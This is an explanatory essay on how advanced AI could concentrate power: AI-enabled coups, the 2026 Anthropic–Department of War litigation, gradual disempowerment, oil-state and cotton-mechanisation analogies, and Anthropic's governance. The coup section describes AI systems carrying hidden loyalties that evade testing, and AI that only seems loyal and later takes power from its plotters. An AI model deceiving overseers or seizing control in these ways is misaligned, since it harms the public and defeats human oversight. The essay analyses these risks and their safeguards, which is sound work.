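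Leaders could also replace officials with AI. Governments don't have the staff to enforce many laws fully. With cheap AI, a president could fully enforce those laws against opponents while ignoring violations by friends. Obedient AI would not leak the plan or refuse to carry it out, as human officials might.

Military machines that reliably refused unlawful orders would block this route to a coup. But generals may not want weapons that make their own legal judgements, particularly in a constitutional crisis, when courts and politicians disagree about what the law is. Dividing command among many officers would also block this route, as would keeping enough human soldiers to defeat the machines.

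### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also appear to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. If an army adopted such a system widely, that person could take control of part of the army from outside the chain of command.

For such a coup to work, someone would have to give the AI a hidden loyalty without colleagues noticing. The loyalty would have to survive testing, and the military or government would then have to rely on the system for something important. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to try this, though an employee, an official or a foreign government could too.

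In 2025, researchers could already train models to deceive users about their aims, but the deception was crude and easy to find. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would be very hard then. They expect it to become easier if AI takes over building AI and fewer people are there to notice anything wrong.

Better AI could help investigators too. Much depends on whether outside auditors have good enough tools and access to check the most advanced company's work. Buying military AI from several independent suppliers would also help, because a hidden loyalty in one supplier's system would then affect only part of the army.

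### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

A small group with much better AI than everyone else might not need to control the army's AI at the start. It could use its own AI to break into military systems, design new weapons or plan a political campaign to remove limits on a leader's power.

The group would need a large lead and enough time to use it before anyone stopped them. *AI-enabled coups* gives several reasons to expect such a lead. Training costs are rising, so fewer organisations can compete. A company whose AI can do AI research might improve its models much faster than its rivals. A government might also merge the leading projects into one for national security.

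Access could also narrow inside a project. Developers sometimes keep strong models from the public for safety reasons, but a chief executive or president might demand unrestricted use. Once AI could do the researchers' work, few other people would need access to the latest model or even know what it could do.

Hacking would be most dangerous if many military systems shared the same weaknesses, because an attacker could then disable some and take over others at the same time. Such an attack would be harder if militaries bought varied systems and used strong AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers could exploit them.

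Secretly building an army seems to require more assumptions. Making weapons today takes workers, suppliers and factories, so somebody usually notices. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine a company that has already automated its industry and can quickly switch its robots to making drones. The company would first need to own a lot of machinery, which would give a government years of warning. An official with access to secret budgets might be harder to spot.

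### Laws, audits and shared control

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup. They suggest, more tentatively, a firm rule that fully autonomous weapons must never fire on a country's own citizens. Human soldiers would then have to deal with any uprising, and could refuse.

Such a rule is easier to apply than a general duty to obey the law, because a machine would not have to determine which side was right in a constitutional dispute. It would still have to identify its location and the people it was aiming at. Different groups would need to test it in many unusual situations before anyone relied on it.

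Independent auditors would check models for hidden loyalties. They would need access to a model's inner workings, its training data and ideally the code that produced it. Companies could also divide development among separate teams, and store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places so that people could tell if anyone later changed it. They may resist much of this because it would slow work down or expose trade secrets.

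Grave actions could require approval from several people. If five officials must all agree, and each independently has a 30% chance of approving an illegal order, the chance that all five approve it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. But a leader who can dismiss anyone who refuses will eventually find five who agree. The rule therefore protects people much better if the officials answer to different institutions, such as the army, the legislature and the courts.

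A powerful leader might remove these safeguards on the way to seizing power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept this, but think that many people would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Safeguards could prevent those opportunities. Other powerful people would also have a reason to defend the safeguards, since few could be sure that they would end up in charge.

### Slow armies, rival models and unreliable accomplices

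One reason for doubt is that armies adopt new technology slowly. The US government spent 18 months vetting Anthropic, the maker of Claude, before letting it support top-secret work. Robots that could replace infantry would presumably need much more testing.

But armies can adopt technology faster in a war. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*, the US military relied heavily on Claude to choose targets in Iran in 2026, and Claude helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This is good evidence that the military will quickly adopt AI for planning and analysis, but much weaker evidence that it will soon replace the people who could refuse to carry out a strike.

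Rivals with similar AI would also make a coup harder. If one company used its model to attack the army's computers, the army could use another company's model to defend them. *AI-enabled coups* says the danger is much greater when one project is far ahead, but argues that leaders could still misuse their positions when several projects are equally strong. Competition between companies is probably a better protection against a coup by a company than against a coup by a president, who may be able to buy AI from all of them.

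A plotter would also have to trust the AI. Human accomplices sometimes betray a plot, and AI might too if its makers had failed to give it the goals they intended. Most plotters would avoid AI that was obviously unreliable, but they might use AI that only seemed loyal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that a coup using such AI could succeed at first, and the AI could later take power from the plotters. The risk of disloyal AI might therefore prevent some attempts, but it would make the remaining ones more dangerous for everyone.

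### Anthropic and the Department of War

A dispute in 2026 brought some of these questions to court. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the dispute's early history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

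On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Hegseth also warned that the department might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin noted that this law would have treated the company as essential to national security, not as a threat to it.

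Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department.

The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. A day later Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memorandum justifying the decision, emailed Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

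Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had used two different laws. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that a judge in San Francisco blocked the measures later that month while the case continued. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to do the same. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court did not want to interfere with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war, and thought the financial risk to one company was relatively contained.

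| | Military procurement law (Section 3252) | Federal supply chain law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
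| Effect | The court set the designation aside | The designation remains in force |

Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had not given the company a fair chance to respond. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but not that it could use a contract dispute to cut the company off from unrelated business. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* reported that Michael said after the ruling that the company was still a designated risk.

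The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result, partly because the 2018 law is broader. The majority concluded that the department could exclude Anthropic even if the company had good intentions. The judges also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions on AI regulation (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

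On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), that it probably would. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

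### Who should set the limits?

For the government, the dispute is about whether a private company can overrule elected leaders. Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

In his memorandum, Michael also raised a concern similar to the fear of hidden loyalties. He warned that Claude was a "black box" and that Anthropic might disable it or change its behaviour during a war. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could do this once Claude was running on the department's systems. The company could not change the model, shut it down or see what the military asked it. But the D.C. Circuit pointed out that the military will need newer versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them.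 Testing each version before using it would reduce this risk, if the tests were good enough.

Anthropic agrees that the government should make military decisions, but says that a supplier may refuse to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. If so, a promise to use AI only lawfully would give Americans little protection against mass surveillance.

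The contract was a weak safeguard in any case. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two bans and could not see whether the department was obeying them. *AI-enabled coups* recommends putting limits in government contracts partly because a government can't rewrite them alone. But the department could still punish Anthropic for refusing to change this one, and go to a competitor. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, none of which would have a veto.

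A public refusal can still matter if others join in, as it did in Manila. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did former heads of the US armed services. The D.C. Circuit's ruling could discourage other companies from taking the same position. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

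Congress could settle the question more fairly by writing limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance into law. Those limits would apply to the department whichever company it used, and voters could hold the legislators who wrote them accountable. The limits would still depend on courts willing to enforce them and on officials and soldiers willing to obey the courts.

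## What happens to people's power when their work is not needed

Workers and taxpayers can refuse to cooperate just as soldiers can. When miners strike, the mine's owner loses money every day until they return. When enough people refuse to pay a tax, the government has to drop it or spend a lot on collecting it. These refusals work only because somebody needs the labor or money that people are withholding. If machines dug the coal and taxes on those machines paid for the government, a miners' strike would cost the owner nothing and a tax revolt would cost the government very little.

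Governments are still far from that point. In 2022, taxes on company profits supplied only about 12% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Most of the rest came from taxes on what people earn and spend.

A ruler who no longer needed people's work would also lose a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and content. Suppose a year of school costs the government $10,000 and raises a pupil's later earnings by $3,000 a year for 40 years. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $36,000. If AI does the work the pupil would have done, the government gets back nothing. It might still pay for schools because parents vote or ministers care about children.

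Businesses might not always need ordinary people as customers, because owners sell things mainly to get money to buy other things. An owner whose machines could make almost anything could have them build a palace or a fleet of rockets, and trade with the owners of land and energy for whatever else they needed.

### Two versions of the argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well because they could not run without human participation. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them just by being needed, which the paper suggests may matter more. This second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

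People can lose this influence without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one whose AI makes decisions faster, and a country that insists on human officers may fear losing a war. Companies that grow rich from AI can then spend their money lobbying for wider use of it. Governments could tax those companies and support everyone else, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed them.

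In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or what the government does. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford to live.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, start from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. They expect states and companies that live on income from AI to behave the same way.

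| | Kulveit and colleagues | Drago and Laine |
|---|---|---|
| Who ends up with power | Possibly no human at all, as AI systems make more and more decisions | The people who run states and AI companies, at least for a while |
| Why it happens | Competition rewards whoever replaces people | Investing in people stops paying |
| Worst outcome | Human extinction | Most people cannot support themselves and nobody helps them |
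| What to do | Measure and limit AI's influence, and strengthen human control | Build AI that keeps people economically useful, and strengthen democracy |

Drago and Laine's version is closer to the fear that a narrow elite will hold power. Kulveit and colleagues add that the elite might lose control too, which could happen only if AI systems ran things that no human can follow. When a reader asked why *The Intelligence Curse* hardly mentions extinction, the reply was that catastrophic risks are enough to justify the action it calls for.

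*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a gradual loss of human power. This combination is open to doubt, because people losing their jobs would still have votes for years and could use them to slow AI down. Kulveit and colleagues expect lobbying and rivalry between countries to defeat such attempts. They may be right, but this is a political prediction that doesn't follow from the economics.

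### Democracy as a concession

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain why an elite might give other people the vote. People who could revolt want a larger share of the country's income. The elite can promise them a larger share, but these people have no reason to believe the promise will last once the danger of revolt has passed. Giving them the vote makes the promise harder to break.

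Suppose a country produces 100 units a year, of which the elite takes 50 and everyone else gets 50. A revolt would destroy part of the economy but leave the elite with nothing and everyone else with 60 a year. People can organise a revolt only in a crisis, such as a famine or a lost war, and a crisis comes about one year in five.

In a crisis year the elite could offer the people 80, but the next year, with the threat gone, it would go back to giving them 50. Over time the people would average 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 50 = 56, which is less than the 60 they would get by revolting, so they would revolt. If democracy would give them 65 every year, they would accept it, and the elite would keep 35 instead of nothing.

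The elite's other choice is repression. If that costs 20 a year, the elite keeps 30 and does better under democracy. If AI cuts the cost to 5, the elite keeps 45 and does better by repressing people.

AI could also make generosity cheap for the elite. If machines raised output to 1,000 while the people still got 50, the elite could double the people's income by giving up 5% of output. But the people would have no way to stop the elite from taking the money back.

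Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote, fits this account well. Its sponsor, Earl Grey, said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places near the farm labourers' riots of 1830 and 1831 elected more supporters of reform. But Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman (2012) found conflict between rich and poor in only just over half of the transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000. People have also won the vote because elites quarrelled among themselves or foreign governments applied pressure.

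People who lose their jobs could still riot, and might have more time and reason to do so. Acemoglu and Robinson's account therefore implies that people would lose power mainly if AI also replaced the police and soldiers who might refuse to stop the riots. Their account also gives less reason to worry about existing democracies, where an elite would have to take the vote away from people who already have it.

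### The mechanical cotton picker

Cotton planters in the American South relied on Black workers long after slavery ended, and then stopped needing most of them within about 25 years. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) describes how planters had kept these workers from leaving. Anti-enticement laws banned hiring another planter's workers, and vagrancy laws made it illegal to be unemployed and homeless. By 1900 most Southern states had used poll taxes and literacy tests to stop Black people from voting.

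Planters also offered protection from other white people's violence. This was valuable to workers who could not rely on the police or courts, and they lost it if they left. Hornbeck and Naidu express the planter's advantage in a simple equation:

local wage = outside wage − *a* − *m*

Here *a* is the value of the planter's protection and *m* is the cost of moving, spread over time. If a job in Chicago paid $20 a week, protection was worth $4 a week and moving cost $5 a week, a planter could keep a worker by paying $11 a week.

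In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. The Red Cross set up refugee camps, but local planters effectively controlled them. Guards whipped people who tried to leave, and planters could apply to have their workers sent back. One large company moved its workers by special train to its own camp.

These efforts destroyed much of workers' remaining trust that planters would protect them, and the flood had already driven many people from their homes. In the equation, both *a* and *m* fell. Hornbeck and Naidu compared flooded counties with similar dry ones in the same states, and found that the Black share of the population fell by 14% in the flooded counties between 1920 and 1930. It had not recovered by 1970. Counties along other major Southern rivers, which had no such flood, had no similar decline.

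Planters bought machinery after they lost workers. By 1940 the value of farm equipment had risen substantially in flooded counties relative to dry ones. Land prices did not jump, which suggests that planters didn't expect to gain from the change and had good reason for fighting to keep their workers.

The machine that replaced the pickers came later. In 1944 Howell Hopson, a planter near Clarksdale, Mississippi, calculated that picking a bale cost him $5.26 by machine and $39.41 by hand. American farms picked nearly all their cotton by hand in 1945 and with machines by 1970 (Grove 2002).

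Historians disagree about how many workers the machines pushed out. *The Second Great Emancipation* (Holley, 2000) argues that workers in the Mississippi Delta mostly left for better opportunities, and that the machines let cotton farming continue without them. According to Grove and Heinicke, Holley still attributed 40% of the loss of farm labour to machines and much of the rest to higher factory pay. They object that this kind of comparison ignores cotton prices and government farm programmes.

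Mechanisation also changed what large landowners wanted from the government. Alston and Ferrie (1993), in *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South*, argue that these landowners had used their political power to keep out federal welfare programmes, because workers with another source of help would depend less on their employer. Once machines picked the cotton, landowners had less reason to object. Their need for Black workers' labour had made it harder for those workers to get public help.

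Some of what followed was much closer to what Drago and Laine fear. In Greenwood, Mississippi, local leaders voted in the early 1960s to stop distributing federal food. *The Greenwood Food Blockade*, from the Southern Foodways Alliance, reports that the decision left more than 20,000 sharecroppers and farmworkers without a reliable supply of food. Civil rights organisers saw it as punishment for their work there. Jamie Whitten, a cotton planter who controlled farm spending in the House of Representatives, killed a federal programme to teach displaced Black farmworkers to drive tractors. In the 1960s, planters and other landowners in Whitten's district, about 0.3% of its people, got $23.5 million in farm subsidies, while the 59% who lived in poverty got $4 million in food aid.

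Yet Black Southerners won the vote in those same years. In Mississippi, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from about 7% before the Voting Rights Act of 1965 to about 60% in 1967. If people's political power depended only on how much their rulers needed their work, Black Southerners' power should have been falling.

Many of those who left had gone to Northern cities where they could vote and where employers wanted them. Chapel, who studied the migration's effects on the South, found evidence that it also helped the Black workers who stayed. Those who stayed were also customers who could put pressure on businesses, as Black passengers did when they boycotted the buses in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955 and 1956. And they had allies in Congress and the federal courts whom local planters did not control.

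The mechanical cotton picker replaced workers in one industry while factories elsewhere were hiring, so the people it displaced could look for other jobs. AI might take away that option.

### Oil and democracy

A rentier state funds itself with income such as oil revenue, so it depends little on taxing its people. Both Kulveit et al. and Drago and Laine use these states as evidence of how governments behave when they don't need their citizens' money.

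In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after Ross allowed for income, religion and several other differences. The pattern also held outside the Middle East and for exports of other minerals, but not for farm exports. Ross found some evidence that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and buy loyalty, and that it pays for stronger security forces.

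Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons can mislead. Saudi Arabia, for example, has oil and no democracy, but it might have been a monarchy without oil too. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, in some cases from the 19th century, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and in many of their tests countries became slightly more democratic.

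Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the answer depends on the period. Before the 1970s, foreign companies owned much of the world's oil industry and kept a large part of the profits. Governments in many countries then took over the industry, and the money went to the rulers. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil did hinder moves to democracy after these takeovers.

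One problem with both approaches is that governments partly choose how much oil to pump. Kevin Tsui (2011) avoided this by looking at oil discoveries instead. Tsui estimates that a country that finds 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, is nearly 20 percentage points less democratic 30 years later than it would have been on its earlier trend. The estimate is less precise when Tsui measures oil per person.

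The dispute isn't settled, but there is fairly good evidence that oil has helped existing autocrats stay in power since the 1970s. There is much less evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships.

Norway is the best-known example of a democracy that oil did not damage. It had been a stable democracy with a competent civil service for more than 60 years when drillers struck oil in 1969. The government saved much of the revenue in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion by 2025, or more than $300,000 per person. But oil supplies only about 30% of the government's revenue. Most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay taxes, so the government still needs them. Norway is good evidence that strong institutions can manage a windfall, but it doesn't show what would happen if the government no longer needed people's work or taxes and only those institutions protected their power.

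Oil-rich autocracies differ greatly in how they treat their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from oil and other resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's rate was still 109 in 2010.

The rulers of Oman and Equatorial Guinea did not need taxes from the public. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion in Dhofar province, while Equatorial Guinea's ruler faced no comparable threat. This supports Acemoglu and Robinson's view that people who can threaten a ruler get concessions even when the ruler does not need their work. Drago and Laine accept this but expect AI surveillance and armed drones to make such threats much less effective.

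### How far AI resembles oil

Oil and AI can both bring in a lot of money with few workers, and both need large investments that only a few organisations can afford. AI could be worse in some ways. Oil states still need soldiers, officials and engineers, whereas AI might replace all of them. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to educate people for other work. Saudi Arabia has encouraged new industries partly because it can't count on selling oil forever.

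But an oil state collects its money from one industry that can't move. Private companies own most advanced AI, and they could build data centres in another country if a government taxed them too heavily. The history of oil suggests that this difference matters, because Andersen and Ross found that oil harmed democracy only after governments began collecting most of the profits themselves. A government that taxed a handful of AI companies would depend on their owners, which could be just as bad for everyone else.

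AI might also be much less profitable than oil. A barrel of oil that costs $10 to pump can sell for $70 because other producers' costs are higher and the big exporters limit supply. If several companies offer equally good AI, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price is close to the cost of running the AI. Most of the benefit would then go to the people and businesses that use AI, though the owners of scarce chips, land and electricity could still get rich.

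The comparison with oil works best where one government or company controls AI that others can't match. If AI is cheap and many companies sell it, people might still lose their jobs, but no single ruler would live off the proceeds.

### Employment in 2026

All of this depends on AI making people's work unnecessary, and so far it has not done so on a large scale. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found no widespread job losses from AI. But in the occupations where AI can do the most, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was about 19% lower in June 2026 than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed jobs. A year earlier the gap was 15%.

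Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people, but there is less sign that they are dismissing young workers. Jobs have declined mainly where people use AI to automate tasks. Young workers have done worst in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, while employment has risen among experienced workers whose skills come from practice.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences appeared before generative AI came into wide use, and the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys.

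Other studies found smaller effects or none. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national survey to measure unemployment among new American graduates in the summer of 2026. Unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, or relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. It also did not rise significantly when Fairlie and Wu included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

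Both results can be right. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a café instead is missing from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' count of programmers, but isn't unemployed.

The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, so something else probably caused at least part of the fall.

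Together these studies suggest that AI may have weakened the bargaining position of some young workers, but they give no sign that it has done so for workers in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found little effect on base pay.

Good wages in 2026 are less reassuring than they seem, because wages could be good now even if people later stop being necessary. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which AI gradually takes over every task. Wages rise at first, because machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, and then collapse before the machines have taken over everything.

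### Will organisations slow it down?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace more than the technology will. AI may find new drugs much faster, for example, but somebody still has to test them on patients, which takes years. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet.

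They also see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended work. When they had AI agents carry out research projects, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

Delay would give people time to use the power they still have. Electricity took decades to change factories, and in that time workers organised unions and won new laws. But Kulveit and colleagues worry about slow change as well. If AI took 40 years to make most work unnecessary, people would end up with just as little to withhold as if the change had been fast.

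How much leverage people keep depends on why the change is slow. If companies can't do without human judgement, the people who supply it keep their leverage, and may even gain some, because other work can't proceed without them. If the only obstacle is a rule that a human must sign each form, the signer's leverage lasts until someone changes the rule. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, argue that even very capable AI gives no reason to expect a bureaucracy without people. If they are right, governments will still need officials, who can object or resign.

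### Pensioners and power without work

People also have power that does not come from their jobs. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter works, and courts protect the property of people who have never earned a wage. Pensioners have this kind of power. In the 2024 American presidential election, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with fewer than half of those aged 18 to 24. In 1981, when President Ronald Reagan proposed cutting pensions for people who retired early, the Senate rejected the idea 96 to 0.

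Pensioners' power comes partly from their pensions. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell shows that older Americans became much more active in politics as Social Security, the public pension, grew. The program gave them money, free time and a benefit to defend.

Another group of Americans with votes and little paid work did much worse. The main cash benefit for poor families with children, Aid to Families with Dependent Children, lost almost half its real value in a typical state between 1970 and 1996. Congress then abolished it and put a time limit on its replacement. The people who received the aid were fewer, poorer and less likely to vote than pensioners. Most voters expected to grow old, but few expected to need this benefit. Many also thought pensioners had earned their money by working.

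Pensioners can also win concessions where elections are not free. In January 2005 the Russian government replaced free bus travel and medicines with cash payments that many pensioners thought were too small. Thousands of them blocked roads in protest, and the government raised pensions and let regions restore some of the benefits. The protesters' lack of jobs did little to weaken them, and the police's reluctance to beat old people in the street probably helped them.

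Even so, pensioners live among workers, who pay for their pensions. Many of those workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves, so a government that stopped paying pensions would anger the workers it depends on. The example shows that a large group can keep its power without working, but not that a whole population could.

Kuwait comes closer to that case. Its citizens pay no income tax, oil provides most of the government's revenue, and foreigners do most of the work in private companies. Most employed citizens work for the state. For much of the time since 1963, Kuwaitis have had an elected parliament that could question ministers and force them out. This gave them more power than people in most oil monarchies have had. But in May 2024 the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis kept their salaries and subsidies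 but lost their main way of opposing the government.

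## Who controls advanced AI now

If machines did most of the work, whoever controlled them would gain much of the power that workers and taxpayers have today. No single person or company controls advanced AI in late 2026, but every company that builds frontier models, the most capable of their time, depends on the same few suppliers.

### From chips to customers

Control is most concentrated in chip manufacturing. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips other firms have designed, had 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC had 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These figures include chips for phones and cars, so they understate TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips,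 nearly all of which it makes.

Nvidia designs most AI chips, though Google, Amazon and AMD design their own. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together own over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five companies that build frontier models.

Customers' spending is concentrated too, but the leaders change quickly. In December 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88% of what businesses spent on language models. OpenAI's share had fallen from 50% to 27% in two years, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 40%.

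Counting the companies at each layer makes control look more dispersed than it is, because some companies operate at several layers and own shares in others. Google designs chips, runs data centres, builds its own frontier models and owns 13.4% of Anthropic, a direct competitor. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that seven companies bought Anthropic shares privately when it went public, and that five of them already sold it chips or computing capacity.

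### How market share becomes political power

A company with a large market share gets a lot of its customers' money, but it can still have little political power, which is the ability to impose decisions on people who never chose to be customers.

Lobbying is the most familiar way to turn wealth into political power. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, so the companies' spending partly cancels out.

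Money has not made the industry popular in Washington either. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI's leaders are becoming "a monumental political liability". When several of them called for regulation in September, they met "political intransigence" (PBS News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026).

A company could also gain power over a government that depends on it, but only if the government can't replace it quickly enough. If a tax office could not work without one supplier's AI, ministers would hesitate to regulate that supplier. But the Department of War, which relied on Anthropic's Claude to choose targets, was still able to blacklist the company because OpenAI was ready to take over.

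Control of access may matter more. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently make its AI's answers worse for users who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. Konwinski's main complaint is that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

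### Who can decide at Anthropic

Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its internal rules are unusually easy to study. Its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist | Yes |
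| F | One share, held by a company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few matters | No |

Anthropic's board has seven seats, and the general vote fills three of them. The seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the company, but if four of them agree, they can outvote all other shareholders and choose all three of those directors. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if the founders can't agree, their shares are voted in the same proportions as the public's.

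The trust fills the other four seats. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. They include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. A board can dismiss a chief executive, so the trust could in principle remove Dario Amodei by choosing directors willing to do it.

The founders and employees can together overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The trust therefore protects better against one founder acting alone than against founders and staff who agree. Its position should strengthen with time, because the founders' share lapses once the company has had fewer than three founders remaining for 90 days, while the trust's share never expires.

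Formal votes can also matter less than they seem to. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The employees had this leverage because OpenAI could not build models without them. If AI did most of the research, staff could no longer reinstate a chief executive, or stop one, by threatening to leave.

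Outsiders also have some influence. Anthropic's suppliers have almost no votes, but their contracts cover when it can draw on promised financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. The government has much blunter tools, including the bans and threats it used in 2026.

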